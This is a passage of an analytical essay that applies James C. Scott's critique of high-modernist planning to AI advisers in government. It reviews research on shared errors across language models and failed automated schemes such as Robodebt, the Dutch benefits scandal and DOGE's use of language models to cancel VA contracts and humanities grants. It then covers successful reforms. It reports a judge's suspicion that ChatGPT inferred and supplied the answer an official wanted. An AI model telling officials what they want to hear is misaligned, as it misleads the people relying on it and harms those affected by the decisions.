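Henry Farrell points out in *High Modernism made our world* (Programmable Mutter, 2024) that Scott's categories don't fit language models well. A model simplifies the text it learned from, but it does not work by explicit rules, so it is not technical knowledge in Scott's sense. It is not mētis either, because it has not learned by long practice in a particular place. Farrell leaves open whether models can capture tacit knowledge better than the planners' rules did.

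This combination makes a model's advice hard to supervise. Readers can check technical knowledge, such as a forester's tables, step by step. People can judge practical knowledge by its record, since villagers know whose mangoes the ants ruined. A language model's reasoning is hard to check step by step, and a model advising on housing in Los Angeles has usually faced no consequences for its advice there.

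Developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks such as programming, which is closer to learning through practice and probably gives the models something like a programmer's feel for code. Training them this way for housing would require thousands of decisions with known results, and the results take years to arrive. A model can also learn from what caseworkers have written in reports and online discussions, which is far more than any planner in Scott's book could read, but it still misses whatever nobody recorded.

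In the Cosmos Institute essay, the bank manager senses during a loan meeting that something is wrong with a business owner's story. A model could learn from recordings of such meetings, but somebody would have to decide what to record, and might include the words but not the handshake. The essay concludes that a system always depends partly on the judgment of the people who chose its data. That is true, but those people don't have to foresee what matters, because a video may contain clues that nobody thought of when they switched on the camera. The model's practical value depends on how well it predicts which loans will fail, which a bank can test.

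### When the missing knowledge is moral

A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but a housing agency has no such test for how to weigh danger on the street against the chance of a lasting tenancy. It needs to know what people value and what they would accept. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) applies Hayek's idea of scattered knowledge to ethics. The comparison is useful because people know things about their own lives that bear on what would be fair to them. For example, an applicant may care more about living near her sister than about having a second room, and no public record will show it.

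AI could help supply some of this local knowledge. A model can interview thousands of applicants in their own languages, at any hour, and report what they said. This would raise R for facts about what people want. But the sparkling-water problem is more serious here. An applicant who has slept outside for years may not know how much she values privacy over company until she has tried both. The interview might also change her answer by suggesting what a reasonable person would say.

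Acceptance raises a separate problem because the applicant has to give it. Suppose a model predicts with 90 percent accuracy whether an applicant would agree to a particular apartment, and the agency assigns 100 apartments on its predictions without asking. About ten people will be living somewhere they would have refused. The other ninety would have agreed, but nobody asked them, and some may resent that. The agency can fix both problems by asking. Better predictions make it easier to offer people suitable apartments, but the agency still needs to let them accept or refuse.

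The simple model becomes harder to use because b and c measure distance from the best policy, and people disagree about what that policy is. The agency may record a caseworker's decision as bias when, by her values, it corrects the agency's mistake. But if officials in most towns look down on the same minority, b is large nearly everywhere, and a center that overrules them may be right. So when a recommendation goes against what people in every district want, data on what they want cannot show whether it is a sound moral correction or the model's shared error c.

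### Do different models make the same mistake?

The size of c matters less if different agencies use models with different faults. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested how much models' values differ. They used 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit to write 15,000 questions, each with four actions that expressed different values, such as security, achievement or kindness to others. They counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each of ten values.

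The resulting profiles were almost identical, with a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. So an agency would get much the same balance of values whichever model it chose, while two randomly chosen caseworkers might disagree sharply.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Each person answered about 110 questions, while most models answered all 15,000, so the people's profiles are much noisier. Two models can also choose "security" equally often but in different dilemmas. Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain the strongly negative correlations among people, and the models are strikingly similar across two countries with different politics.

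Huang and colleagues also found that the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the people's average. This might suggest that c is close to zero, at least for Americans. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported a less comforting result in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and compared the answers with a survey of about 95,000 people around the world. Most models were further from the country they most resembled than any two countries were from each other.

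The paper's measure of squared distance has one part for the difference between averages and another for the difference in spread. About 92 percent of the gap came from the averages, so the measure is closely related to c². The models' answers also varied little. Of the 21 models the paper examines closely, 11 gave less varied answers than the people of any country did.

The two findings are compatible because a correlation doesn't measure how large the differences between values are. Suppose people choose three values 8, 10 and 12 percent of the time, and a model chooses them 2, 10 and 18 percent of the time. The correlation is perfect, but the model's choices are far more one-sided. Huang and colleagues found that models gave more extreme scores than people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the same pattern in the Moral Machine, a study of whom a self-driving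 car should spare. Larger models matched people's average preferences but were nearly certain where people were divided.

For the housing agency, this would mean that a view held by 60 percent of people could decide nearly every case. The model would be right about what the majority thinks but would still serve badly any district where most people think otherwise. To replace local judgment, a central agency needs to know how districts differ, and the model would give it little information about that.

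These results don't show that all models are alike, since Zhang and colleagues list some that came closest to a human type they call the "Dynamic Challenger" and others that came closest to "Conventional Authority". Claims about similarity also depend on the comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give much the same answers even to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that it compared those answers with answers to unrelated requests. Any two poems about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. They found that some extra similarity remained under a fairer comparison and that changing the prompt made answers more varied, but they do not claim to have settled the matter.

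Even partly shared errors weaken the common safeguard of asking several models and averaging their answers. Suppose ten models each have a typical squared error of 25. Averaging reduces it to 2.5 if their errors are unrelated, but only to 20.5 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. On a test of guessing which emoji went with a message, Zhang and colleagues found that two older models repeated their own answers far more often than they answered correctly.

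An error that every district shares is also hard to notice. When one district's caseworkers make a mistake, its results look worse than its neighbors', and somebody may ask why. If a model makes the same mistake everywhere, all the districts do equally badly, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The agency could find the error only by checking the model against something independent, such as results from districts that kept their own methods or answers from tenants who were asked directly.

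Thinking Machines proposes making the models themselves differ by letting organizations change a model's internal settings to suit their own values. It argues that human values "resist consolidation", and that each laboratory makes the problem worse by using its last model to help train and judge the next one. It thinks instructions alone change a model only superficially. Under this proposal, models would share fewer errors, but local bias would return. A housing agency under pressure from landlords could train its model to prefer tenants who never complain, and applicants would find that preference harder to detect than a caseworker's. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the power to shape a model deeply can also be used to do harm.

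## Automated government schemes that failed in democracies

Automated systems that repeat one mistake nationwide have done serious harm in democracies with free elections, independent courts and a critical press. Australia used a fixed formula to claim debts from welfare recipients. The Dutch tax office used a statistical score to choose which parents to check. American officials used language models to help choose which contracts and grants to cancel. Of these systems, only the language models resembled an adviser, because their output included reasons.

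Scott expects failures in democracies too, though milder ones, so these cases do not refute him. They are useful because inquiries, courts and reporters have documented them in detail, including who knew what and when.

### Robodebt

Australians on income support reported their earnings every two weeks, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office recorded the total that each employer had paid them in a year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing the two records to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010. If the records did not match, the department asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient could not produce payslips that were sometimes years old, the department divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real earnings.

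A simplified example shows how this invents a debt. Suppose the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above $100:

benefit = $600 − 0.5 × (earnings − $100), but never more than $600 or less than zero

A fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. For the other half she has no work and correctly receives $600 a fortnight. She earns $26,000 a year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

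| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | Not claimed | $150 |

The formula calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, a total debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing. The error always goes against people who claim only when they have no work, because averaging moves earnings from the weeks when they worked into the weeks when they did not.

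Even accurate tax figures could produce this result, because an annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money, and no amount of computing power could have recovered those dates. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analyzed government data for the later inquiry, found that almost none of the recipients had stable earnings. Averaging would have been harmless if most of them had steady jobs. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, though he could hardly believe then that officials were doing it.

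Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its final report, *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

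Warnings came early and from many sources. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging of this kind did not comply with the law. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, recalls in *Royal commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023) that he heard from distressed constituents and took their complaints to ministers and the Ombudsman in 2016. A tribunal repeatedly struck down debts based on averaging, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Because each ruling settled only one person's debt, the department could accept the loss without appealing and keep applying the same formula to everyone else.

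Legal aid lawyers brought a test case in the Federal Court in 2019, but the department wiped their client's debt, which left the judge with nothing to decide. They brought another, and in November the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and canceled the remaining debts. The scheme had lasted more than four years, about three of them after the criticism had become loud and public. The commission's 57 recommendations included giving a body the power to monitor automated decisions.

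### A risk score for Dutch parents

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it chose whom to check using a self-learning model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not explain the scores. The official knew only that something was supposedly wrong with the claim, which made it harder to review impartially.

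A high score could ruin parents only because of how the tax office reclaimed benefits. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax office often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that officials treated errors as small as a late document as signs of fraud.

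Heikkilä, writing for Politico, describes a mother named Leysner who struggled with the tax office for nine years. She developed depression and burnout, and separated from her children's father. Her first demand arrived in 2012, around a year before the risk model came into use, so the model cannot have selected her. This suggests that the all-or-nothing rule and the officials' suspicion caused much of the harm, and that the model mainly helped select the people officials pursued next.

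Parliament held two inquiries. The first, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part. The second, which examined how it could have happened, found that the government had acted illegally, that officials had treated dual nationality as a risk factor, and that politicians and the press had whipped up alarm about fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) adds that digitization and budget cuts had reduced help for people who struggled with forms, just as the penalties for mistakes became harsher.

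Outrage over benefit fraud among journalists and members of parliament helped create the harsh policy, and a few of them later exposed it. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax office warned in a memo that the office had acted unlawfully toward a group of parents, and the National Ombudsman criticized its treatment of more than 200 families, but neither stopped the practice. From 2018, the news organizations RTL Nieuws and Trouw and two members of parliament kept asking questions. The country's highest administrative court, which had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, abandoned it in October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

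### Contracts for veterans' care

In February 2025 President Trump gave American agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, had about 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new White House unit for cutting spending, sent the VA a software engineer named Sahil Lavingia, who had no background in government or health care. He started on March 17 and finished the first version of an AI tool the next day. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, later obtained the code and showed it to experts in AI and government purchasing.

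The tool first used a language model to extract basic facts from each contract, such as its value. The model then classified the contract as "munchable", Lavingia's word for cancelable, or not, based mainly on whether the work directly supported patient care and whether VA staff could do it instead. In both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, roughly 2,500 words. Lavingia did not explain in his instructions how a hospital works or which contracts the law requires.

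The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and public databases held the right figures. It marked internet service as cancelable because the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". For a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely, the model extracted no facts and then gave the lack of evidence of clinical support as its reason for canceling. It marked more than 500 contracts as cancelable on the grounds that VA staff could take over the work, although a hiring freeze was in effect.

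DOGE also seems to have corrected the tool only for contracts it failed to flag, not for those it flagged wrongly. In ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, every clarification that responded to a past error dealt with missed contracts. A tool adjusted this way will flag more contracts with each revision, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

It is much less clear how much harm the tool did. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the VA says it canceled nearly 600 in total after several rounds of review by its staff. ProPublica matched at least two dozen canceled contracts to the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The true overlap may be larger, because the VA has not published a reliable list of canceled contracts. Even so, most of the flagged contracts may have survived, in which case the reviewers caught many of the tool's mistakes.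 Lavingia said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output.

The reviewers sometimes had little chance to object. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE was already sending lists of contracts to VA staff, who sometimes had a few hours to defend one. An internal email limited each defense to 255 characters. No court ruled on the tool, and the VA has declined to say whether it will use the tool again. Lavingia published the script himself, and DOGE dismissed him after he gave an interview. Much of what outsiders know comes from his disclosures and from a leak.

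### Grants for the humanities

A lawsuit over humanities grants produced a fuller record because a judge made the government hand over emails and spreadsheets. In early April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, books and archives, canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026) explains how DOGE chose which grants to cancel in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

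NEH staff had rated each grant for its connection to subjects that the new administration opposed, chiefly "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unconnected. He pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

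ChatGPT answered yes for a study of ancient Jewish writings attributed to Moses, research on China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. Its explanation for the last one restated the project and added the tag "#DEI". McMahon suspects that the model inferred what Fox wanted and gave it to him. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that even a slight connection satisfies the phrase "relate at all". The model also answered no for some projects in the spreadsheets.

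Michael McDonald, the agency's acting head, noticed the problem, even though nobody had told him that the explanations came from ChatGPT. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that projects with no DEI component should keep their money, but conceded in the same email that the decision belonged to DOGE. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, and DOGE staff sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

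ChatGPT probably changed the outcome less than its odd answers suggest. DOGE spared only about 40 of the grants made under the previous president, mostly for archives such as George Washington's papers. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". If nearly every grant was going to lose its money anyway, ChatGPT mainly made a political decision look like a review of individual cases. Tanzania's useless village plans helped its officials justify their decisions in a similar way.

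The government argued in court that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and ruled that ChatGPT was the government's chosen instrument (quoted in SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*). The recipients got results quickly, according to the timeline in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Scholars' and writers' associations sued within six weeks, and the court suspended the cancellations in July 2025, less than four months after the letters went out. In May 2026 it found the cancellations unconstitutional and beyond DOGE's legal powers. The government appealed in July 2026.

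### What a reason is worth

The reasons that the language models gave helped critics. McDonald could see from a single sentence that a grant had been misdescribed, whereas a Dutch official who received a bare score had no reasoning to dispute. Experts ProPublica consulted could trace the mistake about internet service to a vague instruction. Robodebt's formula was even easier to check, since a recipient could show that it was wrong with a calculator and payslips.

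None of the schemes ended when someone found an error, because the people who found it could not make anyone act. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common assumption that a decision becomes accountable once a human is formally involved in it. For example, humans took part at every stage in the humanities grants case, but the one who understood the grants had no say.

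Both American cases used models that are now far out of date. Current models can read a whole contract and would rarely misstate its value. They might also respond to Fox's prompt with a question about what he meant by DEI, if he allowed them more than 120 characters. But an official would still choose the question they were answering. In all four cases, officials settled on the purpose beforehand and used the machine to sort people or projects. Because no model proposed the scheme, we can learn more from these cases about how officials use an adviser than about whether an adviser's own large proposals would be sound.

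### Scott's conditions in four cases

| | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | VA contracts | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of machine | Fixed rule | Learned score | Language model | Language model |
| Simplification | One year's income, averaged | A risk score | The first few pages | A short description |
| High-modernist faith | Slight | Slight | Some | Slight |
| Authoritarian power | Over recipients | Over parents | Little | DOGE overruled the agency |
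| Weak opposition | Yes, for years | Yes, for years | In part | No |
| Knowledge left out | When people worked | Why parents made mistakes | What hospitals depend on | Expert reviews of each project |

These scores involve judgment, but simplification is present in every case. High modernism fits worst, because these officials wanted to save money, catch cheats or undo a previous government's choices, not redesign society. Lavingia came closest to Scott's planners when he said it would have been "cool" for the entire federal government to use his script. The overconfidence in the other cases was narrower and consisted mainly of not checking. So an automated scheme can hurt hundreds of thousands of people without a high-modernist vision behind it.

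Every scheme excluded local knowledge, as Scott describes, by bypassing people who knew the cases. But most of what they knew was not the kind of skill that is hard to write down, so the schemes give his theory of practical knowledge little support. The fruit picker's working dates were on her payslips, the value of a VA contract was in a public database, and the merits of a humanities project were in an application that Fox and Cavanaugh did not open. The officials could have learned enough by reading these records. The exception is the VA, where knowing what a ward can do without probably does take experience.

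### Powerless within a democracy

The two remaining conditions fit these cases better if they describe a government's relation to one group of people instead of to a whole country. Australia, the Netherlands and the United States are not authoritarian states, so the conditions seem to fail at the national level. But the barriers that Scott thinks protect citizens of a liberal democracy are weak for people on benefits. They have already had to give the state private details of their work and family. Officials can often take money back by reducing a payment, without going to court first. A politician may gain more votes by being tough on recipients than by defending them. The Robodebt Royal Commission contrasted the attitude that many citizens will need help at some time with the attitude that recipients are a burden on taxpayers.

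This reading improves Scott's account in one respect, because it predicts that bad schemes should last longer when the people they hurt are poor, scattered and unpopular. Robodebt recipients waited more than four years and Dutch parents longer, while the humanities scholars, who had national associations and good lawyers, won a court order in under four months. But the problem was also easier to see in the scholars' case. More than 1,400 people got nearly the same letter within three days, whereas a Robodebt notice looked like one person's private debt, and many recipients must have assumed the mistake was their own.

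The reading also stretches Scott's account. After any failure, somebody can describe the victims as powerless because they did not prevent it. To rule this out, a researcher would have to measure power beforehand, for example by how many members of a group appeal against decisions, how many have a lawyer, and whether an appeal suspends the penalty. The researcher would also have to include automated schemes that worked well, because all four of these became known by failing. "Authoritarian" is also a strong word for governments that obeyed the courts that ruled against them. Mao's officials faced nothing comparable to the Federal Court or the Dutch parliament's inquiries, and such checks are a good reason to expect the harm in a democracy to be smaller and to end sooner.

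Scott does not strictly need the extension, since none of these schemes was a disaster on the scale of China's famine. It is useful in practice because it shifts attention from whether a country is democratic to what a particular person can do about a particular decision. An applicant for housing in Los Angeles lives in a democracy with a free press, but if she has no address, lawyer or payslips, her position is much closer to a Robodebt recipient's than to a historian's.

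## Reforms that shared these features and succeeded

Scott chose his cases because they failed, and the automated schemes in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States became famous for the same reason. Studying failures can show what they have in common, but a supervisor judging a new proposal also needs to know how often schemes with the same features succeed.

### What a list of failures leaves out

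Suppose that 30 out of 100 large reforms fail badly, and that Scott's four conditions are all present in 80 percent of the failures and 40 percent of the successes. These numbers are invented, because nobody has compiled a full list of large reforms.

| | Failed badly | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions present | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| At least one missing | 6 | 42 | 48 |

Someone who studied only the 30 failures would find the conditions in 24 of them and might think that they nearly guarantee disaster. But 28 successes also had them, so the chance that a reform with all four conditions fails is

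(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

The conditions raise the chance of failure from 30 to 46 percent, which justifies a closer look. But a supervisor who rejected every proposal that had them would block 28 good reforms to prevent 24 bad ones. The chance of failure would reach 90 percent only if fewer than 4 percent of successful reforms had the conditions.

Scott calls his four conditions necessary for a full-fledged disaster, so successes that share them do not refute him. If he is right, and we count only such disasters as failures, all 30 failures had all four conditions. A reform with all four would still have only a 52 percent chance of failing, while a reform that lacked one could not end in this kind of disaster. The conditions would then be much more useful for ruling out such a disaster than for predicting one.

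### Smallpox

In 1966 the governing assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved a plan to eradicate smallpox within ten years. The disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in 31 countries. Many governments doubted that eradication was possible, and the plan passed with only two votes to spare, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013). The last natural outbreak came in October 1977, about ten months after the deadline.

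The campaign had some high-modernist traits, including a single goal for the whole world and numerical standards for reaching it. But WHO could not give orders to any government. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, reports that WHO's only authority over national programs was moral suasion, and that no two programs were exactly alike.

The campaign's leaders also chose a better measure than their predecessors had. Before 1967, health officials mostly counted vaccinations. Several countries reported vaccinating at least half their people every year, yet smallpox remained common because the vaccine was poor and nobody checked the work. The new program counted cases and aimed for zero. This measure was almost the same as the goal, although officials could still hide cases.

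The campaign nearly failed in India. Clinics there reported cases through a chain of offices that delayed the figures and sometimes changed them, so WHO and the Indian government sent health workers to look for smallpox village by village. *India and the Himalayan Area*, another chapter of the official history, gives the results of the first big search in October 1973. In the state of Uttar Pradesh, where officials had reported 354 cases the week before, the searchers found 5,989. In Bihar they found 3,826, compared with 134 reported.

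The plan was to find each outbreak quickly and vaccinate the people around it. But in May 1974 Bihar alone recorded more than 35,000 cases, and its health minister wanted to go back to vaccinating everyone, an approach that was easier to explain but had repeatedly failed. Senior staff could not change his mind. Then a doctor from one of the districts said that when a house caught fire in his village, people put water on that house, not on all the others. The minister agreed to wait another month.

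At the end of June 1974, 6,401 villages and city neighborhoods in India had a recent case of smallpox. By the end of December the number was 285, and by the end of June 1975 it was 2. Smallpox always declined in the monsoon season, which helped at first, but the number kept falling through the following spring, when the disease normally spread fastest.

Scott's theory fits how the staff did this work. Two searchers at a weekly market could question 300 to 500 people a day and hear about cases up to 20 kilometers away. Henderson, who directed the global program, recalls that children between 8 and 12 knew nearly everything that happened in their villages. Field epidemiologists carried cash to spend as they saw fit. Beggars with smallpox kept traveling because they had no other income, and administrators had rejected a proposal to house them. Stephen Jones, an American epidemiologist, spent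 1,800 rupees to house and feed one family anyway, and the program later did the same for hundreds of others.

Henderson gives even more credit to a standard product, a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat. A worker could learn to use the new two-pronged needle in 15 minutes and then vaccinate 500 people a day. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with good vaccine before they set up any system for containing outbreaks. The same vaccine worked everywhere because the virus, unlike Tanzania's soils, hardly varied from place to place.

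Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. The rash was unmistakable, people without symptoms did not spread the disease, no animal carried it, and survivors were immune for life. Four earlier campaigns, against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria, had failed, and the one against malaria cost more than $2.5 billion. Judging grand health campaigns by smallpox alone would make them look too promising, just as judging grand plans by Scott's cases makes them look too dangerous.

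Some of the smallpox campaign was coercive. During a 1974 epidemic in the industrial city of Jamshedpur, officials barricaded the bridges and main roads and let nobody pass without a vaccination. According to Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*, forced vaccination was uncommon, but the historian Paul Greenough found heavy-handed methods in India and Bangladesh, including a 1975 visit to a home in Bihar by health officials accompanied by police. Such methods stopped outbreaks but caused resentment that may have hurt later vaccination campaigns. Nobody knows whether persuasion would have worked as fast. *Multifaceted contributions*, an article on India's health workers, criticizes official histories for describing a single unified program and emphasizes the local people the campaign hired for short periods.

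### Land reform in Taiwan

Taiwan's land reform is a harder test of Scott's warnings, because an authoritarian government imposed it on people who could not organize against it. The Kuomintang, China's Nationalist party, moved its government to the island in 1949 after losing the civil war on the mainland. In 1947 its troops had killed thousands of Taiwanese, including many local leaders, after an uprising. Japan's colonial administration had left detailed land registers. Most of the new rulers owned no land in Taiwan, so they lost little by redistributing it.

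In 1949 Taiwan's government capped farm rents at 37.5 percent of the main crop. Many tenants had been paying half or more. In 1951 it began selling public land, much of it formerly Japanese, to farmers. In 1953 it made landlords sell most of what they owned above about three hectares of average rice land. It paid them in bonds and shares in state companies, and let tenants buy the land over ten years.

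Taiwan's economy grew very fast after the land reform, and Joe Studwell's *How Asia Works* (2013) treats land reform as a foundation of growth in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. In the more recent *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950–1961*, Oliver Kim and Jen-Kuan Wang compared townships and found that selling public land raised rice yields, but breaking up private estates did not. They also found that the reform explains only a small part of the growth in yields over the decade.

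The reform still gave many tenants land of their own, and nothing like Tanzania's food crisis followed. Whether it was fair to the landlords is a question of values. Many of them were far from rich, and some owned a small plot jointly with relatives. Crawford, who blames authoritarianism above all for the disasters Scott describes, would need to explain why this authoritarian scheme went fairly well. A likely reason is that it changed who owned the land but let families decide how to farm it. They stayed on land they knew and could still use their practical knowledge.

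### Desegregation in the American South

Federal officials in the United States overrode an unjust local custom. Southern states required Black and white children to attend separate schools and spent much less on the schools for Black children. The Supreme Court ruled segregated schools unconstitutional in 1954, but most southern districts did almost nothing to integrate for ten years. In 1957 President Eisenhower had to send soldiers to escort nine Black students into a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas.

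School desegregation sped up after 1964, when Congress let the government withhold federal money from districts that discriminated. Judges also began to demand plans that worked. The share of the South's Black students in majority-white schools rose from about 2 percent in 1964 to about 36 percent in 1972.

In *Desegregation and Black Dropout Rates* (2004), the economist Jonathan Guryan compared school districts that desegregated at different times. He found that the plans of the 1970s reduced the Black dropout rate by 2 to 3 percentage points and did not change the white rate. Rucker Johnson followed children into adulthood and estimated that five years in desegregated schools raised Black adults' wages by about 15 percent, with no harm to white students. Spending on Black students also rose, so these gains may come as much from better funding as from integration.

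White southerners often defended segregation as a local way of life that outsiders did not understand. Some predicted that desegregation would ruin the schools, but Guryan's and Johnson's results count against that prediction. Others thought that the races should be kept apart, and no amount of local experience could make that belief practical knowledge. Black parents and teachers knew at least as much about the local schools, but many could not vote, so a planner who consulted "the community" through its elected officials would have heard only from white people.

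The free institutions that Scott values also protected segregation. White opponents used state legislatures, lawsuits and their seats in Congress to delay the reform for a decade, while Black churches and civil rights organizations kept demanding it. Because civil society was strong, the outcome depended on which groups had more power, and for a long time the defenders of segregation did.

The reform also wasted practical knowledge. Many districts closed Black schools and dismissed their staff instead of sending white children there. In *School Desegregation and Black Teacher Employment* (2022), Owen Thompson estimated that moving from full segregation to full integration cut the number of Black teachers in southern districts by about 32 percent. Local white officials made most of these decisions, so more local control would probably not have saved the teachers' jobs.

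### A program that asked the villagers

If plans fail because they exclude local people, programs that include them should do better. From 2005 to 2009, a project in Sierra Leone called GoBifo, or "move forward", gave villages grants of about $5,000 each. Facilitators spent months helping residents decide how to spend the money, and insisted that women and young people take part. In *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel compared 118 villages randomly selected for the project with 118 that were not. They wrote down what they would test before they saw the results.

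The project villages ended up with better public facilities and more trade. The project also aimed to change how villages made decisions, but the researchers found no lasting effect on this. Women and young people had no more influence than in the other villages, and residents were no better at organizing new projects themselves.

Eleven years after the project began, Casey and colleagues found that the gains in facilities and trade had lasted and that village institutions had improved modestly. They also asked experts to forecast the results. Policymakers from Sierra Leone were too optimistic, so knowing the country did not make their forecasts accurate.

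GoBifo gave villages useful things and did no great harm. It was disappointing in its attempt to change who makes decisions, an aim that came from outside and challenged the authority of chiefs and elders. Residents can help choose a good site for a well without wanting that change.

### Two critics of the book

Seabright, who described the successful vineyard, thinks Scott conflates two arguments. The first, which Seabright finds compelling, is that planners mistook a neat appearance for good results. The second is that all systematic plans based on simplification are bound to fail. This is a truism if "fail" means only that the plans disappoint their keenest supporters. Seabright says Scott hints at a stronger claim, that the world would have been better off without the plans, but never quite asserts it.

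Seabright's main example is scientific farming, which Scott discusses alongside Soviet collectivization. Seabright grants that scientific farming has caused serious environmental problems, but he sets them against a large fall in the share of the world's people living in severe poverty. He makes a similar point about medicine. Traditional healers discovered inoculation, but they also used leeches, and in some places people still cut umbilical cords with rusty sickles.

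Scott acknowledges many of these achievements, and his four conditions let him distinguish a success that did harm from a disaster. Seabright's criticism is stronger against the conclusions readers draw from the list of cases than against Scott's own argument. For most of the cases, Scott doesn't estimate what would have happened without the scheme, and readers need that estimate to know whether it failed in the stronger sense.

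The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, liked James C. Scott's book but was unsure what it had taught him, because it concedes so much to the other side. Alexander accepts that practical knowledge is valuable. Some of his patients know that a sedative will make them agitated, and he says that doctors often do not believe them. But he finds no way in the book to tell beforehand whether the experts or the local people are right. He also doubts that lessons from peasant farming apply to most modern political disputes, though he thinks they may apply where educated officials tell very poor people how to live, as a housing agency could.

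Alexander's counterexample is Japan's Meiji Restoration, which began in 1868 and successfully replaced most of the country's institutions within a generation. But the Meiji government heeded some warnings. For example, it lowered its new land tax in 1877 after peasant uprisings.

Comparing many territories avoids relying on single countries as examples. During the wars that followed the French Revolution, French armies abolished guilds and feudal privileges in many of the places they occupied. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009) found no evidence that the invasions harmed later economic growth, and no support for the idea that institutions that evolved are inherently better than designed ones. In *The French revolution and German industrialization*, Kopsidis and Bromley challenge the study's dates for the reforms and reject its causal claim. The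 dates matter because a law could exist for years before it changed how anyone lived. The question remains open, but the right kind of test includes every territory, whether or not its reforms succeeded.

### Weyl and Alexander on technocracy

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), the economist Glen Weyl turns Scott's argument against modern experts who use formal methods to optimize policy. Weyl argues that every formal system leaves out something important, and that its designers cannot know beforehand what it is. If the public may judge only the results, a disaster has to happen before anyone reconsiders the design. He therefore wants designs that outsiders can understand and criticize, even if they are less efficient. Weyl calls this quality "legibility", which is almost the opposite of what Scott means by the word, namely how well the state can understand its people.

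In his reply, *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021), Alexander described compulsory vaccination, school desegregation and the interstate highways as arrogant experts overriding the public, to show that the description fits good policies too. He also asked whether Scott's disasters were "man-bites-dog" stories, interesting because they are rare. This is the selection problem again, and neither writer had the counts of successes and failures needed to settle it.

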